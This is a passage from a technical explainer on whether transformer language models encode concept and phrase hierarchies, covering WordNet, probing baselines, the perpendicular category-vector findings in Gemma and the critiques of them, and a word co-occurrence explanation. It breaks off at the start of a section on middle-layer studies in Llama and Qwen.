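# Do transformers form latent hierarchies, and does making them explicit help?

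## What a latent hierarchy is and how one is looked for

A latent hierarchy is a nested structure of concepts or phrases that a model's input does not contain but that researchers can find in the model's internal representations. The sentence "the owl that ate the mice sleeps" has two kinds of nesting. Its concepts nest because an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Its phrases nest because "that ate the mice" is part of the subject, which is part of the sentence. The input is only a row of seven words, but the phrase nesting explains why "sleeps" agrees with "owl" rather than the nearer noun "mice", and the concept nesting lets anyone who believes the sentence conclude that some bird sleeps.

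Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, learn from flat text of this sort by predicting missing or following words. They may or may not learn to represent the nesting. If they do, a separate question is whether it would help for their designers to build the nesting in from the start or extract it afterwards.

### Taxonomies, and why they are not quite trees

The chain from owl to animal belongs to a taxonomy, a hierarchy of "is a" relations. The usual benchmark for taxonomies is WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning, so "board" the plank and "board" the committee have separate entries. According to *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), one concept falls under another if native speakers accept the sentence "an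 x is a kind of y". Each noun synset points to a more general one, its parent. The chain from canary, for example, goes through finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate to animal. Few chains have more than a dozen levels.

In a tree, every node except the topmost has exactly one parent, but some nodes in WordNet have more. *Sample usage for wordnet*, a documentation page for software that reads the database, shows dog with two parents, canine and domestic animal, so its child corgi has two routes upwards. Such a structure is called a directed acyclic graph, in which links have a direction and never loop back, but a node may have several parents.

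Few noun synsets in WordNet have more than one parent. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 1,421 among the 82,114 in WordNet 3.0, or about 1.7%, and nearly all of these have just two. Devitt and Vogel, in *The Topology of WordNet*, found 2.28% in an older version. But the percentages understate the effect, because some synsets with multiple parents are high in the hierarchy. "Person" falls under both organism and causal agent, so every kind of person does too.

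Some of the double parents in WordNet are redundant. For example, helium is linked to both noble gas and chemical element, although noble gas already falls under chemical element. Others mix two relations, as with spoon, which is both cutlery and a container. Koeva and Hristov propose relabelling most of the surplus links as something other than "is a", most often as links that state what a thing is for. WordNet's coverage is also uneven. Devitt and Vogel note that it lists Limerick as an Irish port city and a type of poem, but lists Drogheda, an Irish town of similar size, only as a battle. So when a model's categories disagree with WordNet, the error is not always in the model.

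### Parse trees and artificial grammars

A parse tree is a hierarchy of parts, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Unlike a taxonomy, in which "owl" falls under "bird" in every sentence, a parse tree holds for one sentence only. For example, "the mice that the owl ate sleep" has almost the same words as the first example but a different tree. A model could in principle store a taxonomy once, in a fixed vector for each word, but it would have to work out a new parse tree for each sentence. Evidence that a model has one kind of hierarchy is therefore not evidence that it has the other.

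For natural sentences the "correct" tree comes from linguists, who may disagree with one another and with whatever the model does. Researchers can avoid the problem by making up a language. A probabilistic context-free grammar is a set of rules with probabilities that generates sentences by repeatedly expanding hidden symbols. ("Context-free" means that a rule may expand a symbol whatever stands on either side of it.) Three rules are enough for a small one, with S for sentence and NP for noun phrase:

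```
S  → NP sleeps                  probability 1
NP → the owl                    probability 0.7
NP → the owl that NP saw        probability 0.3
```

Starting from S, the first rule gives "NP sleeps", the third turns this into "the owl that NP saw sleeps", and the second replaces the remaining NP to give "the owl that the owl saw sleeps". The probability of this sentence is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Whoever runs the grammar can record every expansion and so knows the tree for certain, but a model trained on the output is given only the words. Some artificial grammars, such as the Random Hierarchy Model, are regular enough for theorists to calculate how much data a model should need to learn the hidden tree.

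To predict when "sleeps" can come, a model of this toy language has to track how many clauses are still open. A count is enough for that, without a tree. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has found the tree, so researchers have to examine its internal representations.

### What there is to look at inside a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, typically of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. The hidden state passes through a series of layers, and each layer updates it using the hidden states of other tokens. After the last layer the model compares the hidden state $h$ with an unembedding vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the probability:

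$$P(y \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_w \exp(h \cdot u_w)}$$

After "the owl that ate the mice", the odds of "sleeps" against "sleep" therefore depend only on $h \cdot (u_{\text{sleeps}} - u_{\text{sleep}})$. Moving the last hidden state along that difference raises those odds, which is why so much of the research is about directions.

The unembedding vectors are the same for every sentence, so they are a natural place to look for a taxonomy. Parse trees differ between sentences, so they can only appear in something that also changes, such as the hidden states. Findings about the unembedding vectors don't automatically apply to the hidden states, or vice versa. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, which reviews the idea that models represent concepts as directions, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that the mathematical theory covers only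 the last layer, while experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

The order of a transformer's layers is the order of computation, and it need not run from specific concepts to general ones, with owl in an early layer and animal in a late one. Owl, bird and animal could all be present in one layer, or could appear across layers in any sequence. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes studies in which sentiment is easiest to read in the middle layers and fades towards the end, which a simple progression from specific to general would not predict. Slack (2025), in *On Hierarchical Encoding and Reasoning in Deep Transformer-based Generative Models*, probed language models layer by layer to map where linguistic hierarchies emerge. Measurements of this kind are needed to link depth in the network to depth in a hierarchy.

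### Three questions that are easy to confuse

There are three questions to ask about a latent hierarchy: whether an observer can read it off the model, whether the model uses it, and whether making it explicit helps. Lee and colleagues separate the first two, calling them the formation and the use of a representation, and note that a probe alone cannot establish use. The third requires a different kind of experiment, one that compares two models, or two tools for analysing a model, only one of which has the hierarchy built in.

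Positive answers to the first two questions may make a positive answer to the third less likely. Supplying parse trees by hand may add little if a transformer already learns them from plain text and relies on them, and there is more to gain if it fails to learn them.

The question of whether transformers form latent hierarchies has no general answer. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation is testable only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white stone, and got 62–75% right. When the classifiers instead had to tell whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model had encoded the board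 by whose stones they were, not by colour. A search for WordNet's categories could likewise fail because the model encodes the same information in a different way.

### Probes and null baselines

The classifiers in the Othello study are probes. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property, such as whether a word names a bird, from the hidden states of a frozen transformer. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score, such as 87.8, means very little without something to compare it with.

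A probe may learn the labels itself instead of reading them from the model's representations. With enough capacity, it can memorise which words carry which label. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to give each word a random label, train the same probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real ones.

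$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, and more flexible probes tend to have low selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something spurious. Low selectivity therefore does not show that the property is missing.

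This check also has a flaw. It subtracts a probe's score on random labels from its score on real ones, which assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels. But each random label depends only on the word, so a hidden state that identifies the word already contains the information needed to predict the label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech and tested a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this check it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Belinkov adds that the check suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences, which makes it awkward to use for parse trees.

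A null baseline is the result that the same measurement gives where no hierarchy has been learned. Random labels provide one such baseline, and an untrained network provides another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, BERT, a well-known language model, had its weights set at random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on this network predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so the probe can learn from what remains. Researchers using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, have also found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

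Geometric evidence also needs a null baseline. Two random vectors in a 2,000-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.02 in magnitude. If two concept vectors are perpendicular, as a theory predicts, the first thing to check is whether random vectors would be too.

None of these baselines shows that the model uses what a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so learning it gave the models no advantage, but probes could still detect the property.

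### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. In the owl sentence, a researcher might take the hidden state just before the verb, alter the part that the probe uses to detect a singular subject, and check whether the model now assigns a higher probability to "sleep" than to "sleeps".

Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model got better on sentences designed to test agreement, and its general performance hardly changed, so the model was using information the probe had detected. Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties such as parts of speech from the hidden states, and found that properties probes could detect with high accuracy did not always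 matter much for predicting words.

A null result from an intervention is weak evidence, though, because networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. When a researcher disables one pathway, another can take over. A positive result can also mislead, because an artificial change may activate a pathway that plays no part in normal processing, and some causal methods find tidy explanations even in random networks. Two sensible checks are to compare the intervention's effect with that of a change of the same size in a random direction, and to confirm that the intervention leaves outputs unrelated to the hierarchy unchanged.

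### What "help" would mean

Three benefits are commonly claimed for explicit hierarchies, and each is vague until someone says how to measure it.

Sample efficiency is how little training data a model needs to reach a given performance. Let $N(a)$ be the number of training tokens a model needs to reach score $a$ on a fixed test. The gain from an explicit hierarchy is $N_{\text{flat}}(a) / N_{\text{explicit}}(a)$, so a value of 2 means the explicit model needs half as much data. The two models should be the same size and use the same amount of compute, and if one of them gets hand-drawn parse trees, the comparison should count the labour of drawing them. The ratio may also depend on $a$, since a large gain at low scores can shrink to nothing at high ones.

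Updatability is how easily one fact or concept can be changed so that its consequences change with it and nothing else does. WordNet's design shows the ideal. Miller and colleagues describe it as an inheritance system, in which a property common to all birds is stored once, under bird, and the entry for canary only points to bird. Correcting the entry for bird therefore corrects what is inherited by every kind of bird. A test for a transformer must measure both the share of dependent answers that change as they should and the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, since an edit that damages the whole model could do well on the first measure. The test also needs a list of exceptions, because a new fact about how birds fly should not be applied to ostriches.

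A system can have categories without storing shared properties once at the category level. Collins and Quillian found in 1969 that people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and take longest over "a canary has skin". This would be expected if people looked up singing under canary, flying under bird and skin under animal. But later experiments found that people also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that an ostrich is, which the number of steps can't explain because both are one step from bird. Miller and colleagues report that most psycholinguists accept a hierarchy of nouns in memory, but that it was still unclear whether people inherit properties or store them repeatedly. A transformer could likewise represent an owl as a kind of bird but store every fact about owls separately.

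Interpretability is the hardest of the three to define, because a diagram of animals branching into birds and mammals seems to explain the model whether or not the model works that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a usable standard, judging an explanation by how well it lets people predict and manipulate the system and how well it holds up under noise and in new conditions. To apply this standard to a hierarchy, researchers could give one group of people a tree of features and another group the same features as a flat list, then compare how well each group predicts the model's output on new text and changes that output as intended.

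## Noun categories in the output vectors of Gemma

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for a taxonomy in the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. Most of their results concern Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers. They predicted that the vector for a concept such as bird would equal the vector for its parent, animal, plus a second vector at right angles to the parent's, and reported this pattern across more than 900 WordNet categories. Critics then made up their own categories and found what looked like the same right angles among them.

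### What a vector for "animal" must do

The prediction starts from a definition of what it means for a vector to represent a concept. Suppose a model is about to continue "I have a", and someone adds a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to its last hidden state. If the vector represents only the concept animal, an animal word should become more likely, but the odds of the next word being French rather than English should stay the same, because a word's language can vary independently of its meaning. For hierarchies, Park and colleagues also require that the relative odds of different animals stay the same. If the vector made "dog" more likely relative to "parrot", it would be a blend of animal and mammal.

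Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the hidden state changes the log odds of "dog" against "parrot" by $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{parrot}})$. This is zero only if the two words have the same dot product with the vector. So all animal words must have the same dot product with it, and all other words must share a different one, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The condition also fixes the vector's length, which Park and colleagues scale so that an animal word's dot product equals the length squared. Dividing any word's dot product by that squared length then gives 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. Park and colleagues expect the values in a trained model to cluster around 1 and 0 rather than match them exactly.

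The right angle comes from applying the same condition to birds. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ must not change the odds of a bird against any other animal. The direction that changes those odds and leaves everything else alone is $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$, so the two must be perpendicular:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

In two dimensions, for example, animal could be (3, 0), bird (3, 4) and mammal (3, −2). The bird vector is the animal vector plus (0, 4), which is perpendicular to animal. Bird minus mammal is (0, 6), also perpendicular to animal. The theory also predicts that animal minus plant is perpendicular to bird minus mammal, and that successive steps down a chain, such as animal minus organism and bird minus animal, are perpendicular to each other. A child's vector is therefore longer than its parent's, by the Pythagorean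 theorem.

Joining the vectors of a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a shape. If a model can give the members any combination of probabilities, the shape has to be a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. If the three vectors lay on one line, no movement along that line could raise the probability of fish without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side raises the probability of fish and leaves those odds unchanged.

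### Whitening and the estimate of a concept vector

All of this depends on how one measures angles, which the model's behaviour does not determine. For example, suppose two tokens have perpendicular unembedding vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we replace the second vector with (1, 1) and every hidden state $(p, q)$ with $(p, q-p)$, the dot products are still $p$ and $q$. The model therefore gives every token the same probability as before, but the angle between the two vectors shrinks from 90° to 45°.

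Park and colleagues therefore choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, are perpendicular. They estimate these coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1/2}\,\big(u_y - \mathbb{E}[u]\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[u]$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ are the mean and covariance over the whole vocabulary. Whitening centres the 256,000 vectors at zero, then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without rescaling them, the predicted right angles did not appear.

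The vector for a category $w$ comes from the whitened vectors $g_w$ of the words that belong to it:

$$\tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}(g_w)\rVert}, \qquad \ell_w = \big(\tilde g_w \cdot \mathbb{E}(g_w)\big)\,\tilde g_w$$

The first formula takes the members' average vector and gives less weight to the directions in which the members differ, because under the theory they should all score the same. (The dagger denotes a pseudo-inverse, used because the matrix may not have an inverse.) The second formula sets the length to the members' average score. This method is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to find the direction that best separates a group from everything else. A plain average would also work as an estimate, but the members' scores along it vary more.

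A covariance matrix for 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from 50 or 100 words. Park and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one.

### The test on WordNet

For each WordNet synset, Park and colleagues collected the words of all its descendants, so "dog" counts towards both mammal and animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. If a category had several parents, they used only one.

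They first checked that the category vectors exist. They estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and scored the remaining 30%. After dividing by the vector's squared length, the scores were close to 1 for these unseen words and close to 0 for random words. As a null baseline, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might have the vector of "invoice". The unseen words then scored close to 0. This is the best evidence in the paper, because a vector fitted to some bird words can only pick out other bird words if their unembedding vectors have something in common, and neither whitening nor high dimension can create that similarity.

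The cosines between category vectors also followed the WordNet hierarchy. Siblings such as bird and mammal had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Separate features for animal, mammal and bird would therefore overlap heavily and be hard to tell apart, which is one reason to build the hierarchy into sparse autoencoders.

For most noun categories, the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to zero. Results were similar for the verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B.

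Park and colleagues also ran an intervention in which they added the vector for a contrast between two parent categories to the hidden state. They then calculated how the log odds changed for pairs of words that differ on this contrast and for pairs that differ only on a contrast lower in the hierarchy.

| Contrast added | Word pairs compared | Change in log odds (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
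| plant to animal | plant, animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 |
| plant to animal | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | fluid, solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 |
| fluid to solid | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | scientist, contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 |
| scientist to contestant | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds for mammal–reptile pairs barely change on average, but the changes have a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair more than triple or fall to less than a third.

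The intervention also doesn't show that Gemma uses an animal direction when it processes text. The change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two tokens' vectors, so it is the same for every sentence and can be calculated without running the model. The numbers in the table are therefore only the geometry of the vectors expressed in terms of probabilities. For this table, Park and colleagues also used vectors estimated from all the words, including the ones they then compared.

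### Emotions, nonsense and random vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and the simplices arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. A forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, first raised this objection after running Park and colleagues' code on two word lists from ChatGPT. One list grouped emotion words under categories such as joy, sadness and anger. The other had five meaningless categories, the first beginning with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine.

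In the plots, joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories looked much like the animal categories and also formed simplices. When the critics later replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model, the animal categories still showed right angles and simplices.

Whitening is part of their explanation. It removes correlations between dimensions, and if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make every token's vector perpendicular to every other's. Any hierarchy anyone cared to invent would then have the predicted geometry. The critics' example has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors that can all have length 1. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes", and they name one type of blegg, the "lant", whose only member is a.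 Taking the average of the members as the category vector, blegg is $(a+b+c)/3$ and lant is $a$, so

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

The lant is a perfect child of the blegg, and neither word means anything.

The critics' write-up defines blegg as the sum $a+b+c$ instead of the average. With the sum, the calculation gives $1 - 3 = -2$, and the right angle disappears. The objection therefore works only with the average, but Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a vector also gives the average here. The members' mean score along the direction $a+b+c$ is $1/\sqrt{3}$, and the vector of that length in that direction is $(a+b+c)/3$. The other right angles in the example, such as the one between blegg and the difference between two types of blegg, hold with either definition.

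Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. The critics reply that it doesn't have to, since random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

The case against the simplices is even stronger, because any handful of categories will form one. Three points, for example, form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which essentially never happens by accident in 2,048 dimensions. A reader of the forum post drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but these lay closer to the centre than those of the animals. One would expect this difference if the animal words share a direction, because vectors with nothing in common mostly cancel out when averaged.

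### Which baselines count

Kiho Park replied under the forum post that the plot of joy and sadness had never used a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, so neither pair was perpendicular. The cosine between joy and sadness was still positive, and the critics continued to worry about what it means for steering a model if a method doesn't give opposites vectors that point in opposite directions. Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and said that a new version of the paper had them.

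One of the new baselines pairs each category with a random parent. The cosine between parent and child-minus-parent was then far from zero, and Park took this to show that high dimension alone doesn't produce the right angles. But the parent's vector $p$ appears on both sides of this cosine. If the child's vector $c$ is perpendicular to $p$ and both have length $L$, then

$$\cos(c - p,\, p) = \frac{c \cdot p - p \cdot p}{\lVert c-p\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert} = \frac{0 - L^2}{\sqrt{2}\,L \cdot L} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

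Two unrelated vectors thus give about −0.71 by arithmetic alone. The baseline shows only the obvious fact that a randomly chosen parent is not the real one, and it would look much the same if the unembedding vectors were pure noise.

The other baseline keeps the real hierarchy but shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. This time the right angles remained, which supports the critics. Park and colleagues explain in an appendix that when every word in the child category is also in the parent category, the estimates of the two category vectors share those words. With random vectors, this overlap alone makes the parent vector perpendicular to the child vector minus the parent vector, as with the bleggs. Their example is a child category containing dog, sandwich and running, and a parent category containing those words plus France, scientist and diamond.

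They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that parent and child were no longer estimated from the same set. With this change, the cosines were around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and stayed close to zero for the real ones.

A short calculation shows where a figure like −0.2 comes from. Suppose a parent category has 100 words, a child has 50 of them, and the word vectors are perpendicular with length 1. The parent's sample contains 70 words and the child's 35, with about 24.5 in both. If each category vector is the average of its sample, the dot product of child and parent is 24.5 / (35 × 70) = 0.010, but the parent's squared length is 1/70 = 0.014. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is then about −0.24. For real bird and animal words, the dot product and the squared length stay nearly equal even though the samples differ,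 so the estimates must have more in common than shared words.

This control does rule out the explanation from overlap and high dimension. What it adds to the test on unseen words is less clear, since both come down to whether the members of a category share a direction. Once they do, some perpendicularity follows from averaging. The average vector of a parent is the weighted average of its children's, provided the children divide up its words between them. The children's departures from the parent then cancel out, and their dot products with the parent's vector average exactly zero, whatever the data. Only the spread of the individual values around zero can be informative. (Park and colleagues' estimator is not a plain average, though they describe it as similar to one, so for their vectors the cancellation is approximate.)

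The critics are therefore right about the simplices and about most of the evidence based on right angles, but the shared directions are real. Words that WordNet puts close together have similar unembedding vectors in Gemma. The reason for this similarity remains to be explained.

### An explanation from word counts

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a concept vector is for, namely changing one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near one another. They assume that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to co-occur more often, as "tree" does with "plant" compared with "organism". In symbols, if $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding $i$ and $j$ in the same short window of text, then

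$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \left[\, C(\text{dist}(i,j)) + \varepsilon_{ij} \right]$$

where $\text{dist}(i,j)$ counts the links between the two words in the hierarchy and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. They then form a matrix that compares each pair's co-occurrence with chance:

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Two words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts get an entry of 0, and two that co-occur three times as often get 1. No entry can exceed 2. If the noise is small, $M^*_{ij}$ depends only on distance, as some function $f(\text{dist}(i,j))$. Nava and Wyart find that in a real corpus the average entry is positive at short distances and falls roughly exponentially with distance.

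This matrix matters because its eigenvectors determine the geometry of the vectors in word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector. Earlier work had shown that these vectors are in effect the leading eigenvectors of $M^*$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern that assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation among the word vectors follows that pattern.

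For a tree in which every node above the bottom has two children, symmetry determines the form of the eigenvectors of $M^*$. Swapping the birds with the fish leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged, so it also leaves $M^*$ unchanged. Every eigenvector can therefore be either a pattern that depends only on a word's depth in the tree or a split, which is positive on one branch below some node, negative on the other, and zero everywhere else.

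Their main theorem concerns the order of the patterns' eigenvalues. As long as $f$ is positive and falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern with the same sign on every word. Among the strongest splits at each node, those higher in the tree have eigenvalues at least as large as those lower down. This follows because the matrix for splits of a small subtree is a corner of the matrix for splits of a larger one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue. Broad divisions, such as animal against plant, thus come before narrow ones, such as bird against fish.

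### Seven words worked through

Nava and Wyart's example is a hierarchy with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" under "animal", and "flower" and "tree" under "plant". They fitted the function $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the distance between two words in the hierarchy. It gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.572 for parent and child, 0.166 at distance 2, 0.048 at distance 3 and 0.014 at distance 4. A value of 0.572 means that a parent and child co-occur about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance.

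The simplest split separates bird from fish. It assigns opposite signs to bird and fish and zero to every other word, and its eigenvalue is $f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80$. The split between flower and tree has the same eigenvalue by symmetry.

Animal against plant involves six words, and the numbers for animal and for its two children need not be equal. One has to find the right mixture of a split between the two middle words and a split between the four bottom ones, which comes down to a 2 × 2 matrix:

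$$\begin{pmatrix} f(0)-f(2) & \sqrt{2}\,[f(1)-f(3)] \\ \sqrt{2}\,[f(1)-f(3)] & f(0)+f(2)-2f(4) \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.80 & 0.74 \\ 0.74 & 2.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its larger eigenvalue is 2.71. The corresponding pattern assigns 0.45 to animal, 0.39 each to bird and fish, the same values with a minus sign to the plant side, and zero to organism. The split between animals and plants is stronger than the split between bird and fish because animal, bird and fish all co-occur with one another and so reinforce the same pattern. All seven eigenvalues are listed below.

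| Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing (same sign on all seven words) |
| 2.71 | the animal branch from the plant branch |
| 1.80 | bird from fish |
| 1.80 | flower from tree |
| 1.73 | organism from the four bottom words |
| 1.20 | animal from bird and fish, and the reverse among plants |
| 1.06 | the two middle words from the rest |

One can use the same numbers to test Park and colleagues' right angle, since $f$ also gives the dot products between the theoretical word vectors. If the vector for the category animal is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", its cosine with bird minus animal is −0.04, nearly a right angle. If one uses the vector of the word "animal" alone, the cosine is −0.60. The right angle thus holds for averages over categories, and the vector for the single word "bird" is far from the vector for the word "animal" plus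 a perpendicular vector.

### The tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory beyond one example, Nava and Wyart took nouns from WordNet that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, leaving out those with more than one meaning among the candidates. Some words in WordNet have several parents, so Nava and Wyart turned it into a tree by keeping only the parent that placed each of these words deepest. They then sampled smaller trees from this one, each with 15 words over four levels, up to 5,000 trees for each top word.

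Individual eigenvectors are hard to compare, because patterns with the same eigenvalue, such as bird–fish and flower–tree, can mix freely and a little noise is enough to mix them. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the leading $k$ eigenvectors as a group. If $U_k$ holds the leading $k$ from the data and $V_k$ those from the theory, their measure is

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^{\top} V_k \rVert_F^2$$

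which adds up the squared dot products between the two sets and divides by $k$. It equals 1 if both sets span the same space, and for unrelated patterns on 15 words it averages $k/15$, or 0.2 for the top three.

For trees under organism and under cognition, both word2vec and Gemma-2B matched the theory far better than they did with shuffled labels, and the match held for the other starting words. The Gemma results were similar with and without whitening. This answers part of the earlier objection, because whitening doesn't create the order of splits from broad to narrow, whatever it does to the right angles.

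Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' measurement, with the 70% samples, on theoretical vectors calculated from $f$ alone. The cosines between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector clustered near zero, as they did for Gemma. (Nava and Wyart's baseline for this measurement was a shuffled parent, which has the weakness already described.) So a formula with two fitted numbers, which assumes nothing about what concept vectors do, reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues derived from the function of those vectors.

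These tests support the geometry more firmly than the explanation. The word2vec vectors came directly from the eigenvectors of $M^*$, so the match there mostly confirms that word counts follow WordNet. In Gemma, the order of splits doesn't distinguish the two theories. If vectors were built as Park and colleagues propose, each a sum of perpendicular additions down the tree, their dot products would also stay the same when siblings swap places, and they would produce splits of the same form. The main argument for word counts is that they are sufficient, since a table of co-occurrences has the geometry without having any hidden states to steer.

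Nava and Wyart concede that the hierarchy in the unembedding vectors is real and robust, but deny that explaining it requires a mechanism specific to hierarchy. They treat it like other regularities that co-occurrence produces, such as the months of the year falling on a circle. They think the hierarchy may be useful to the model but did not arise because it was useful. That claim about its origin goes further than their evidence for transformers, since their theory covers word2vec and they leave extending it to transformer training as an open problem. A representation's origin also doesn't determine whether a model uses it, so Gemma could well rely on an animal direction that came from word co-occurrence.

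Both theories concern only the last step of the model. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that Park and colleagues' method cannot handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under baseball player. Nava and Wyart leave out ambiguous words, for which a fixed vector is least adequate. For example, "bat" has a single vector for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. Finding out whether a transformer places "bat" under animal in one sentence and under equipment in another would require studying its middle layers.

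## Parents and children in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen

A hidden state in a middle layer belongs to one word in one text, so names of several tokens can be studied there. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues looked for parents and children in the middle layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B ("8B" means eight billion parameters). A linear map fitted on one part of a hierarchy often identified parents in another part, and vectors derived from the map could often change which parent a model output.

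### From Osaka to Japan to Eastern Asia

The study covers five domains: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. Locations, for example, have four levels below the root, with 5 continents, 22 regions, 263 countries and territories, and 27,971 places such as cities. Every entry has exactly one parent, so the problem of "bat" does not come up.

The method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, starts from a prompt in which the model has to name the parent of Osaka. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Sakata and colleagues take the hidden state $s$ of the last token of "Osaka" at layer 12 and the average hidden state $o$ of the tokens of "Japan" at layer 21. They then approximate the model's computation between the two with a linear map:

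$$o \approx W s + b$$

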